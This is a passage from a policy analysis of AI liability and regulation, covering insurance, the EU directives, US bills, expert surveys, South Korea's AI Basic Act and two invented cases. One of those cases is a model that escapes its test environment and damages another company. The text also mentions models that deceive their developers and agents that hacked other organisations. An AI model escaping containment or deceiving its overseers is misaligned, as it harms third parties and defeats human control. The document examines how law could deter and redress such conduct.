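However, some big insurers are starting to exclude AI from their policies, while specialist firms and start-ups offer cover for it, according to Trout, who works for the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Econofact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as its lawsuits might require, and says that insurers lack reliable data on AI losses. According to the non-profits' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

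This may change for ordinary harms. Semafor compares AI with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers lost heavily, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built better risk models. Those models depended on a history of claims, which chatbot injuries are producing but catastrophes are not.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they cannot insure is in effect prohibited. Frontier developers seem to be an exception, because they have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors and can set some of it aside for lawsuits. Deployers such as hospitals and banks have less freedom to go uninsured, so the lack of coverage may make them more cautious than the companies that train the models.

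Compulsory insurance would also have to be very large to make much difference. If the developer in the example had to buy a $10 billion policy, the most that victims could recover would rise to $60 billion, or 6% of the damage. Requiring insurance for the full $1 trillion would amount to a ban, because nobody sells such a policy. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature that wants one should say so openly.

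Under strict liability, victims would not have to show which precaution a reasonable developer would have taken. They must show this in a negligence case, and there is no agreed standard for reasonable containment of an AI agent. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The main objection is that most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless, so a broad rule could burden small developers and useful open-weight projects. Strict liability also doesn't help when a developer can't pay the damages, since the 5% in the example already assumes that the victims win every time.

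### A public backstop

Governments sometimes share the cost of risks too large for private insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners of American nuclear power stations buy private insurance, and after a severe accident they must all contribute to a common pool. The law limits their liability to the total of the insurance and the pool, and Congress decides how to handle any damage above that limit.

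A similar scheme for AI could compensate victims more reliably than a bankrupt developer. A common pool would also give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. But the limit on liability is a subsidy that reduces the incentive to be careful. The government could counter this by charging each developer a premium based on its risk. To assess that risk, it would need much the same inspectors and tests as a regulator.

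### The EU's new directive and the one it withdrew

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, a question still unsettled in American courts. A person injured by a defective chatbot does not have to prove that the company was careless. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury.

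The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. The previous directive let countries cap a maker's total liability for identical defective products at €70 million, and the new one removes that option.

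These changes help people in the Raines' position a great deal but do much less about catastrophic risk. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a power company could not use the directive to recover the cost of a hacked grid. Nor does the directive cover a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, because that model has not reached the market. Unless a country chooses otherwise, a company is also not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that seems well suited to unexpected behaviour in a frontier model.

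The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. The directive would have made it easier to sue over a company's fault, including when an AI system discriminated against someone. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed that the company's fault caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, so neither directive will help a job applicant rejected by biased software.

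### American bills to extend or limit liability

California's legislators dropped liability terms from their frontier AI bill, but they made suits easier through another law, AB 316. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes an obvious defense for a company whose AI agent escapes its control, though the company can still dispute causation or argue that it took reasonable care.

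Senators introduced bills with opposite aims in 2025. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from suits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make while using AI, if the developers publish certain technical information about their models. The argument for this protection is that a doctor can check an AI system's suggestion and is already liable for a bad decision. But a doctor cannot easily spot a fault that appears once in 10,000 patients, whereas the developer might find it by testing.

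Neither the LEAD Act nor the RISE Act would do much about the 5% problem. The LEAD Act would give victims a clearer right to sue, but the company still could not pay them. The RISE Act concerns patients and clients, and a large developer can usually afford to cover their losses. A federal law overriding state AI rules could matter more than either bill if Congress worded it broadly enough to block ordinary injury claims.

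## What comparisons of many laws and surveys of experts found

Several research groups have compared many AI laws or asked experts to rank the dangers and the remedies. In the comparisons, US federal documents discuss weapons and cyberattacks somewhat more often than discrimination, but rarely discuss AI that pursues goals of its own. The experts mostly agree that the dangers are serious but disagree about how strict governments should be.

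### A language model sorts a thousand documents

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, keeps AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and proposals that deal directly with AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues the dangers of AI, used a language model to identify which of 24 risks each document covers. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

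The model scores each document on each risk. A document gets a 1 if it does not mention the risk, a 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, and a 3, or "good coverage", if it clearly describes measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents archived as of 23 March 2026. The most common subjects include weaknesses that let outsiders attack an AI system, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Concentration of power, environmental harm and the dangers of many AI agents interacting are among the rarest.

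The test used only six documents, which is few for a job of this size, and a fuller validation is still under way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk just because it contains governance language. This makes the results for one category, "governance failure", unusable. The category means that rules and oversight do not keep up with AI, so a bill that merely sets up an oversight board should not count. It still ranked near the top, and the *AI Governance Map* warns that the model does not identify it well enough for that ranking to be reliable.

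### What 684 federal documents discuss

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the US federal documents from this work whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It measures breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that amount to good coverage.

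| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth (of 684) | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deceiving people, hacking, helping design weapons or the model copying itself, whether or not anyone misuses the model. One document can count under several headings.

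Weapons and cyberattacks come up more often in the documents than discrimination, and in about as much detail. Privacy comes up more often still, but the same number of documents treat privacy and weapons in detail. These numbers don't support the complaint that talk of catastrophe has crowded out everyday harms, or that everyday harms have crowded out catastrophe. Loss of control is the exception, since only ten federal documents in six years described clear measures against AI that pursues its own goals.

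The appendix with these counts has the definitions of weapons and fraud under each other's headings. This is probably a layout error, because the headings and totals match the main text. If the totals were swapped too, weapons and cyberattacks would appear in 160 documents.

### Why a mention is not a duty

The federal collection includes proposals as well as laws, and counts each document once. A bill that died in committee can therefore score as highly as an executive order that agencies must obey. One of the enacted texts is a section of a flood-forecasting act that suggests AI as a research topic for hydrology fellows. For these reasons, Hung and colleagues say they are mostly measuring attention. Proposals can far outnumber the laws that result. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, only about one in eight state AI bills introduced in 2025 passed.

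AGORA also leaves out a lot of law that binds companies. It generally excludes statutes that apply to AI but weren't written for it, such as discrimination law, which bars an employer from rejecting women because of their sex whether a manager or a program makes the choice. The table therefore probably understates protection against everyday harms more than it understates protection against loss of control, which older law does less to prevent. The table contains no state laws, so it omits California's and New York's disclosure rules, and it stops before the June 2026 federal order on reviewing new models. Some national security documents may also be missing because they are classified.

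Even for an enacted law, good coverage shows only that the text is detailed. New York City's law on hiring software would presumably score well on discrimination, but very few employers published the audits it requires.

### What 272 experts expect

The same MIT group surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 to find out which of the 24 risks matter most (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

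The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before. When they assumed instead that everyone made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, they still put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical mitigation |
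|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are alarming, but the survey defines catastrophe unusually. It counts any harm that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to meet than the one for deaths, because a million deaths would cost a hundred times as much at the value US agencies usually put on a life. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

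California's law sets a far lower threshold for harm, but all the harm must come from a single incident. The survey covers harm over five years and doesn't require a single incident, so many small losses can add up to a catastrophe. This helps explain how unemployment and false information can reach 10%, although neither is a catastrophic risk under California's law.

The percentages are also probably too high. An expert with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. Even after mitigation, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is hard to believe for a risk like exposure to toxic content. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists are specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers. Forecasting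 tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, but for a much larger disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people.

The ranking is more useful than the percentages, but it is also uncertain. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and the margins of error for the top few risks overlap. When every expert could name their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%.

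The survey provides little evidence on which policy instruments work. It did not define "pragmatic" efforts, so one expert may have pictured licensing and another a voluntary code. The fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not evidence that either works. The experts gave most responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and thought users and the public were the most exposed. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes from this that voluntary action is not enough, since a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that do not. This economic argument is sensible, but it is the researchers' own, as the panel did not vote on it. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, is more tentative in an MIT Sloan article, saying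 that laws and treaties "may become necessary".

### Setting the documents beside the survey

Hung and colleagues compared the two bodies of work by industry. For each risk, they converted the experts' rating of an industry's vulnerability into a number between 0 and 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the industry. Experts consider banks and insurers extremely vulnerable to fraud, for example, but only 20% of the federal documents on fraud mention them, which gives a gap of about 0.8. Finance and health care had the widest gaps once the researchers also accounted for depth.

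The method makes almost every industry look neglected. An industry rated 3 out of 5 shows a gap unless half the documents mention it, and most documents are too narrow in subject to mention many industries. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to use the scores only as a ranking. Banks and hospitals are also subject to much general regulation that AGORA leaves out.

A comparison by risk is more relevant to the choice of instruments. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% after mitigation hardly appear in the federal documents:

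| Risk | Chance of catastrophe after mitigation | Federal documents that mention it | With good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 11% | 21 | 1 |

These harms can all occur without a single dramatic event, and one victim can't easily sue one company for any of them. Neither the frontier laws nor the rules on hiring software or chatbots cover them. That does not necessarily call for new AI law, because tax, competition and environmental law already deal with such problems, well or badly. AGORA mostly does not include those laws.

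### RAND's panel and what governments did next

The survey most directly about policy instruments is much smaller. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts whether each of 11 kinds of legal and policy measure would be desirable and feasible for making an AI catastrophe less likely.

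The expert panel was not enthusiastic about most of the policy options, and grew more doubtful about their feasibility over three rounds. It thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, so RAND suggests looking to the states, industry and non-profits.

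RAND published the results in March 2026, but the experts answered in January and February 2025, before any American state had a law on frontier models. Events since then have supported some of their judgements more than others.

**Who would act.** The panel's forecast has been right so far. Congress has passed no general law on catastrophic AI risk, while California, New York and Illinois have each passed one on frontier developers. The forecast runs into the 2030s, so it could still turn out wrong if Congress acts.

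Less than a year and a half after the survey, Illinois passed a law requiring yearly outside audits, so the panel seems to have been too pessimistic about whether a legislature could pass such a rule. Whether the rule is good will remain unclear until the audits begin in 2028.

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that restrictions were feasible, though the controls were far from comprehensive. Sceptics could also cite the episode as a reason to think restrictions are undesirable.

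**Disclosure.** Governments have only partly adopted the panel's favourite idea. California's law imposes a duty backed by penalties, whereas RAND's experts preferred incentives. The difference matters most for near misses, because a company can often keep them secret and disclosing them could help someone sue it. Romanosky and colleagues also recommend well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers who look for dangers in good faith. A duty to publish a safety framework does not give outside researchers that protection.

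The panel also answered before AI agents at two leading developers hacked other organisations. Some members may have changed their minds about compulsory checks since, and in a panel of 24, a few such changes could alter the ranking.

### One author's scores for 21 instruments

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies against 29 risks. A score of 0 means the text does not mention the risk, 1 that it only mentions it, 2 that it contains specific provisions and 3 that it also provides for enforcement. The average score was 0.64. After Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the scores were 0 and only 2% were 3.

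Company policies scored higher than the law on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on security and conflict, while the EU's AI Act scored 0.5. Franklin warns that this result could mislead, because voluntary policies look thorough on technical safety but barely cover problems the companies contribute to, such as market concentration.

This is one person's reading, so it should carry less weight than the other studies. Franklin gives at most 1 point for language in a preamble. The AI Act mentions weapons and hacking in its preamble, but its binding article refers only to systemic risk, which may explain the low score. Someone who read the Act together with its Code of Practice would probably rate it much higher. The numbers also seem inconsistent, because Franklin writes that no company policy got a 3 for any risk, yet an average of 2.3 requires at least one score above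 2.

The overall average means little, because a law that dealt perfectly with biological weapons and nothing else would score close to zero, and not every law should cover all 29 risks. The post also dates from April 2026, before the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models.

### Agreement on neglect, disagreement on compulsion

Franklin finds, as do Hung and colleagues, that economic and social risks get the least attention. Their findings on loss of control seem to conflict. "Alignment and control" is Franklin's best-covered category, with an average of 1.04, whereas AI pursuing its own goals is among the rarer subjects in the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied. The choice of texts probably explains most of this difference. Franklin picked prominent instruments relevant to frontier AI, including the developers' own policies, and those are the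 documents most likely to discuss control. Together, the results suggest that companies have written far more about losing control of AI than the federal government has.

The disagreement about compulsion is harder to explain. RAND's panel put voluntary standards near the top. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reported nearly the opposite, based on a two-round survey of 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives in mid-2024. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice.

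The findings conflict partly because the questions differed. RAND asked what was feasible as well as desirable, so an American who wanted compulsory standards could still doubt that Congress would pass them. European experts were asked what the EU should do, and their survey classed codes of practice as self-regulation, although the EU's code helps companies show that they comply with a binding law. The choice of respondents also matters. Only 19 experts gave full answers in the second round of the European survey, and only one came from industry.

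The two panels agreed more closely on what governments can manage. Just over 80% of the Europeans expected AI to outpace governments over the next ten years, and they tended to rate the policies they most wanted as unlikely. They ranked enough resources for enforcement first among the things that would keep the AI Act useful as technology changes, ahead of the wording of its definitions. Ojanen and colleagues quote one expert who wanted "very competent authorities that can both enforce and advise". New York City's experience with hiring software supports that view, since officials there missed most of the potential problems in the audits they reviewed.

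## Two events traced through each set of rules

The laws are easier to compare when they apply to the same facts, so here are two invented events.

In the first event, a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses it in-house for four months to speed up AI research. The developer then finds that the model has acted outside its test environment and done $40 million of damage to another company, without injuring anyone. In the second event, a bank uses an AI system it built to screen loan applications, and the system wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group.

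In these examples, the developer has over $500 million in annual revenue, has already trained a larger model with more than 10^26 operations, and has not decided whether to release the new one. The developer and the bank are both assumed to operate in the jurisdiction whose law is being applied. This makes the regulators' job easier, since regulators in Brussels and Seoul would have much more trouble with a laboratory in San Francisco.

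### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers both frontier models and everyday decisions. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) calls it the world's first fully implemented law to apply one set of AI rules across all industries.

Article 32, on frontier safety, requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duty applies only if training took at least 10^26 operations, the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could have a broad and significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. According to Park, no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations and probably only a few American ones had, so any company bound by this article would be foreign.

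Other articles cover "high-impact" AI. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) lists the areas, including drinking water, medical devices, and "employment and loan assessments". Companies that provide such systems must manage the risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records.

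The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), one-fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. Kang lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, and disobeying the ministry's order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that fails to comply with Article 32 therefore faces a fine for it only if it also disobeys such an order.

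The ministry is generally deferring investigations and even those fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

### The escaped model

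| Place | Before the escape | On discovery | Afterwards | Deciding provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No safety duties for this model | Reporting is voluntary | Public nuisance suit by the state (uncertain) | SB 53's definition of a frontier model |
| New York, from January 2027 | No safety duties for this model | No duty to report | No penalty under the RAISE Act | The same definition in the RAISE Act |
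| EU | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks (uncertain) | Report a serious incident (uncertain) | Evaluation, and a fine of up to 3% of turnover (uncertain) | Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes research and testing before sale |
| US federal government | The developer may ask for a review | No duty to report under the review | Export-control letter (uncertain) | Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any compulsory licence |
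| UK | The developer may invite government testers | No general duty to report | No AI-specific penalty | None; Britain has no frontier AI statute |
| China | No duty under the generative AI measures | No duty under those measures | Computer intrusion law (uncertain) | Article 2 of the interim measures, which exempts in-house use |
| South Korea | No duty under Article 32 | No duty under Article 32 | No order or fine under Article 32 | Article 32's compute threshold |

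In California, the model's training compute is half the threshold. If the developer had kept training it during those four months and more than doubled the total, it would have become a frontier model. The state would then probably have received a summary of the risks of using it internally, since these summaries are due every three months by default. But the escape might still have gone unreported. The damage is 4% of the $1 billion at which catastrophic risk begins, and nobody was injured, so the developer would have to report the escape only if the model had deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would make this a frontier model, but the escape might still go unreported.

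SB 53's whistleblower protection would still cover a safety employee who saw a catastrophic danger in the second month and reported it to the attorney general.

The EU's rules come closest to covering the escape. The model's training used five times the computing at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. The $40 million in damage would probably qualify even without any injury or deception. The Code of Practice would require a first report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, or within 15 days for property damage alone.

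As with the real escapes, it is unclear whether these duties apply before a model is released. A Paris laboratory preparing a release would struggle to argue that it had no duties, but one that had always meant to use the model only internally could call the project research. The Commission could reply that using a model at work every day for four months goes beyond testing it.

The US federal review begins when a developer plans a release, and this developer has not planned one. The Commerce Department could still send a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Under the deemed-export rule, such a letter could keep the developer's foreign researchers away from an unreleased model. American staff could keep using the model, so the letter would be ill-suited to dealing with poor containment.

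China and Britain have published warnings about loss of control, but neither has a frontier AI law that would require this developer to report the escape. China's May guidelines on agents appear to be advisory, and the inspection power that British ministers proposed in October still needs Parliament's approval.

South Korea's Act does not cover the escape, both because the model is below the 10^26 threshold and because the Act binds companies that "provide" AI, which this developer has not done. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), comments from a software industry group, describes a draft notice on incidents that the ministry was consulting on in August. A company would report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would then describe its initial response within seven days of that report, and explain the cause and the remedy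 within 15 days of the same report.

Under the draft, an incident includes the actual infringement of a person's "life, body, or fundamental rights". BSA complains that this is too vague, because fundamental rights in the Korean constitution range from privacy to property. That vagueness could help the hacked company, because $40 million of damage might have been reportable as an infringement of property rights (uncertain) if the model had been above the threshold and on sale in Korea. In California, the same escape might not be reportable.

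BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants the ministry to specify harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage, and to start the reporting period only when the company has confirmed an incident. It argues that a broad definition could encourage developers to assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. This worry is reasonable, and a list that included major property damage could still cover this escape. Waiting for confirmation is harder to defend, because a developer could delay the report by investigating slowly. New York's rule prevents that delay.

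The draft would also bind anyone whose "substantial modification" takes a model past the threshold. A customer that used another 5 × 10^25 operations to train this model further could take on all the duties, while the original developer would have none. BSA points out that the customer could not see the original training data or test results. A working group has been reviewing the Act since March, and BSA expects it to consider whether a compute threshold still makes sense.

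In all these places, the hacked company could try to recover its losses in court. The developer can afford $40 million, so liability is a better remedy here than it would be for a pandemic. In California, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Criminal law fits less well, since legislators mostly wrote hacking offences for people who break in on purpose. The victim can sue only if it knows whose model was responsible, so if only the developer knows, a duty to report matters more than a right to sue.

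### The biased loan system

The frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, hardly matter here because they address catastrophic risk. New York City's audit law covers only hiring and promotion. Most of the answers come from discrimination and data protection laws that apply whether a person or a program rejected the applicant.

| Place | Before use | When the bank rejects someone | Afterwards | Deciding provision |
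|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No duty under SB 53 | The bank must give reasons under federal law | Applicants can sue (uncertain if the bias was unintended) | Unruh Civil Rights Act |
| New York | No duty under the RAISE Act | The bank must give reasons under federal law | Applicants can sue (uncertain if the bias was unintended) | State Human Rights Law |
| US federal government | No duty under the AI orders | The bank must give reasons | Suits or regulatory action (uncertain if the bias was unintended) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
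| EU | Data protection assessment; bias checks from December 2027 (uncertain for existing systems) | Applicants can ask for human review of automated decisions | Applicants can sue, even over unintended bias | Race Equality Directive; later, Annex III of the AI Act |
| UK | Data protection assessment | Applicants can ask for human review of automated decisions | Applicants can sue, even over unintended bias | Equality Act 2010 |
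| China | Personal data impact assessment | Applicants can ask for an explanation | Penalties or damages (uncertain) | Personal Information Protection Law |
| South Korea | Risk management and human oversight (uncertain) | Notice that the bank uses AI (uncertain) | Ministry order, then a fine if the bank disobeys (uncertain) | Whether the bank "provides" AI |

The legal outcome depends heavily on how the bias arose. Suppose the system has no data on ethnicity but gives lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods. In the EU and Britain, a practice that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage is unlawful unless the bank can justify it, whatever the bank intended. American regulators long read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in much the same way, but in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority. An American applicant may therefore need to find a lawyer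 to bring a case, whereas British law on the point is settled.

The EU's high-risk rules on credit scoring don't apply until December 2027, which is too late for this applicant. Even then, they may not cover the bank's existing system unless its design changes. The applicant can sue now, but without the logs those rules would require.

China's filing procedure does not apply because a loan-scoring system does not generate content for the public. The Personal Information Protection Law is more relevant because it requires an assessment before a company makes automated decisions about people. It also bans unreasonable differences in price and other terms of a deal, but it is less clear whether that wording covers refusing a loan outright.

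South Korea's Act names loan assessments as high-impact, yet the bank may owe its applicants nothing under it. At a seminar in Seoul, reported by 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, a lawyer explained that the bank could argue that it is neither a developer nor a provider of AI under the Act, because it provides loans and uses the AI only internally. If so, it would not even have to tell applicants about the system. The lawyer did not endorse this reading and wanted the government to rule it out.

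The ministry's guideline makes the argument plausible. According to Park, it excludes companies that use AI internally for their own business or that sell only the results. 이 (2026), a lawyer, agrees in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that internal use does not by itself make a company an AI business operator. However, 이's example is staff who summarise documents, and 이 recommends a closer look at loan screening.

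It would help the applicants little if the bank bought the system from a vendor. The vendor would have duties, but it would owe them to its "user", which the ministry interprets as the bank. Park gives the example of hiring software, where the Act protects the company that buys it but not the job applicant. The exception is the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but the Act says only that companies "shall endeavor" to make one.

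Park objects that "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect". Park chaired the group whose draft was the prototype for the official plan to amend the Act, and so is not neutral. But the criticism is hard to answer, because a bank can negotiate with its software vendor, while a rejected applicant has no contract with either. The applicant's best hope may be South Korea's data protection and credit laws, which give people some right to an explanation of automated decisions.

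The ministry makes an exception to the grace period for human rights violations, so it could investigate ethnic discrimination during the first year if the bank counts as an AI business operator. It would probably have to wait until the grace period ends to investigate an escape that cost another company money but injured nobody.

### Instruments and risks

In the table below, "binding" means that a law or order requires someone to act on the risk, even if only by publishing a plan or paying for damage afterwards. "Voluntary" means that a public body offers tests or guidance that companies may decline, and "absent" means that the instrument does not address the risk. The ratings reflect what each text requires, not how well it works. Dates show when rules that are not yet in force will take effect.

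| Instrument | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control, including internal use | Deployment harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding | Binding | Binding, including internal use | Absent |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Binding | Binding | Binding, including internal use | Absent |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027) | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Binding | Binding | Binding; internal use uncertain | Binding if large-scale |
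| EU high-risk chapter (December 2027) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding |
| US federal review | Absent | Voluntary | Absent | Absent |
| US export-control letter | Binding once issued | Binding once issued | Absent | Absent |
| US rules on agencies' own AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent |
| China's filing procedure | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding |
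| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding in general terms | Binding in general terms | Binding in general terms; internal use doubtful | Binding |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding |
| Liability for damage | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |

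The table lists liability as "binding" in every column, even though no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the label is a poor measure of an instrument's strength. South Korea's row also makes its rules look stronger than they are, because the fines are small.

The binding frontier laws all use a compute threshold, but the EU's is a tenth of the others', so the invented model is regulated in the EU but not in South Korea. The EU can also use criteria other than compute to cover a model below its threshold, whereas South Korea uses its additional criteria to exclude models above its threshold.

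The laws also differ on when a developer's duties begin. In the EU, China and South Korea, duties mostly depend on whether the developer offers a model or service to others, although the EU's can begin earlier if a release is planned. California's and New York's laws expressly cover internal use. California therefore has the clearest legal basis for requiring information about a model that is never released, but it requires only a summary of the risks. The EU can require a developer to reduce the risks, but its legal basis is weakest when nobody outside the company can use the model.

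A gap in AI law matters less for the bank because older law applies to the result. A judge does not need to understand the software to see that a lender turned away qualified people from one ethnic group. No older law imposes a comparable duty to keep an AI model contained or to tell the government when it gets out. South Korea's Act could have imposed one, but it relies on the word "provide", which may exempt both the developer's in-house model and the bank's in-house loan system.
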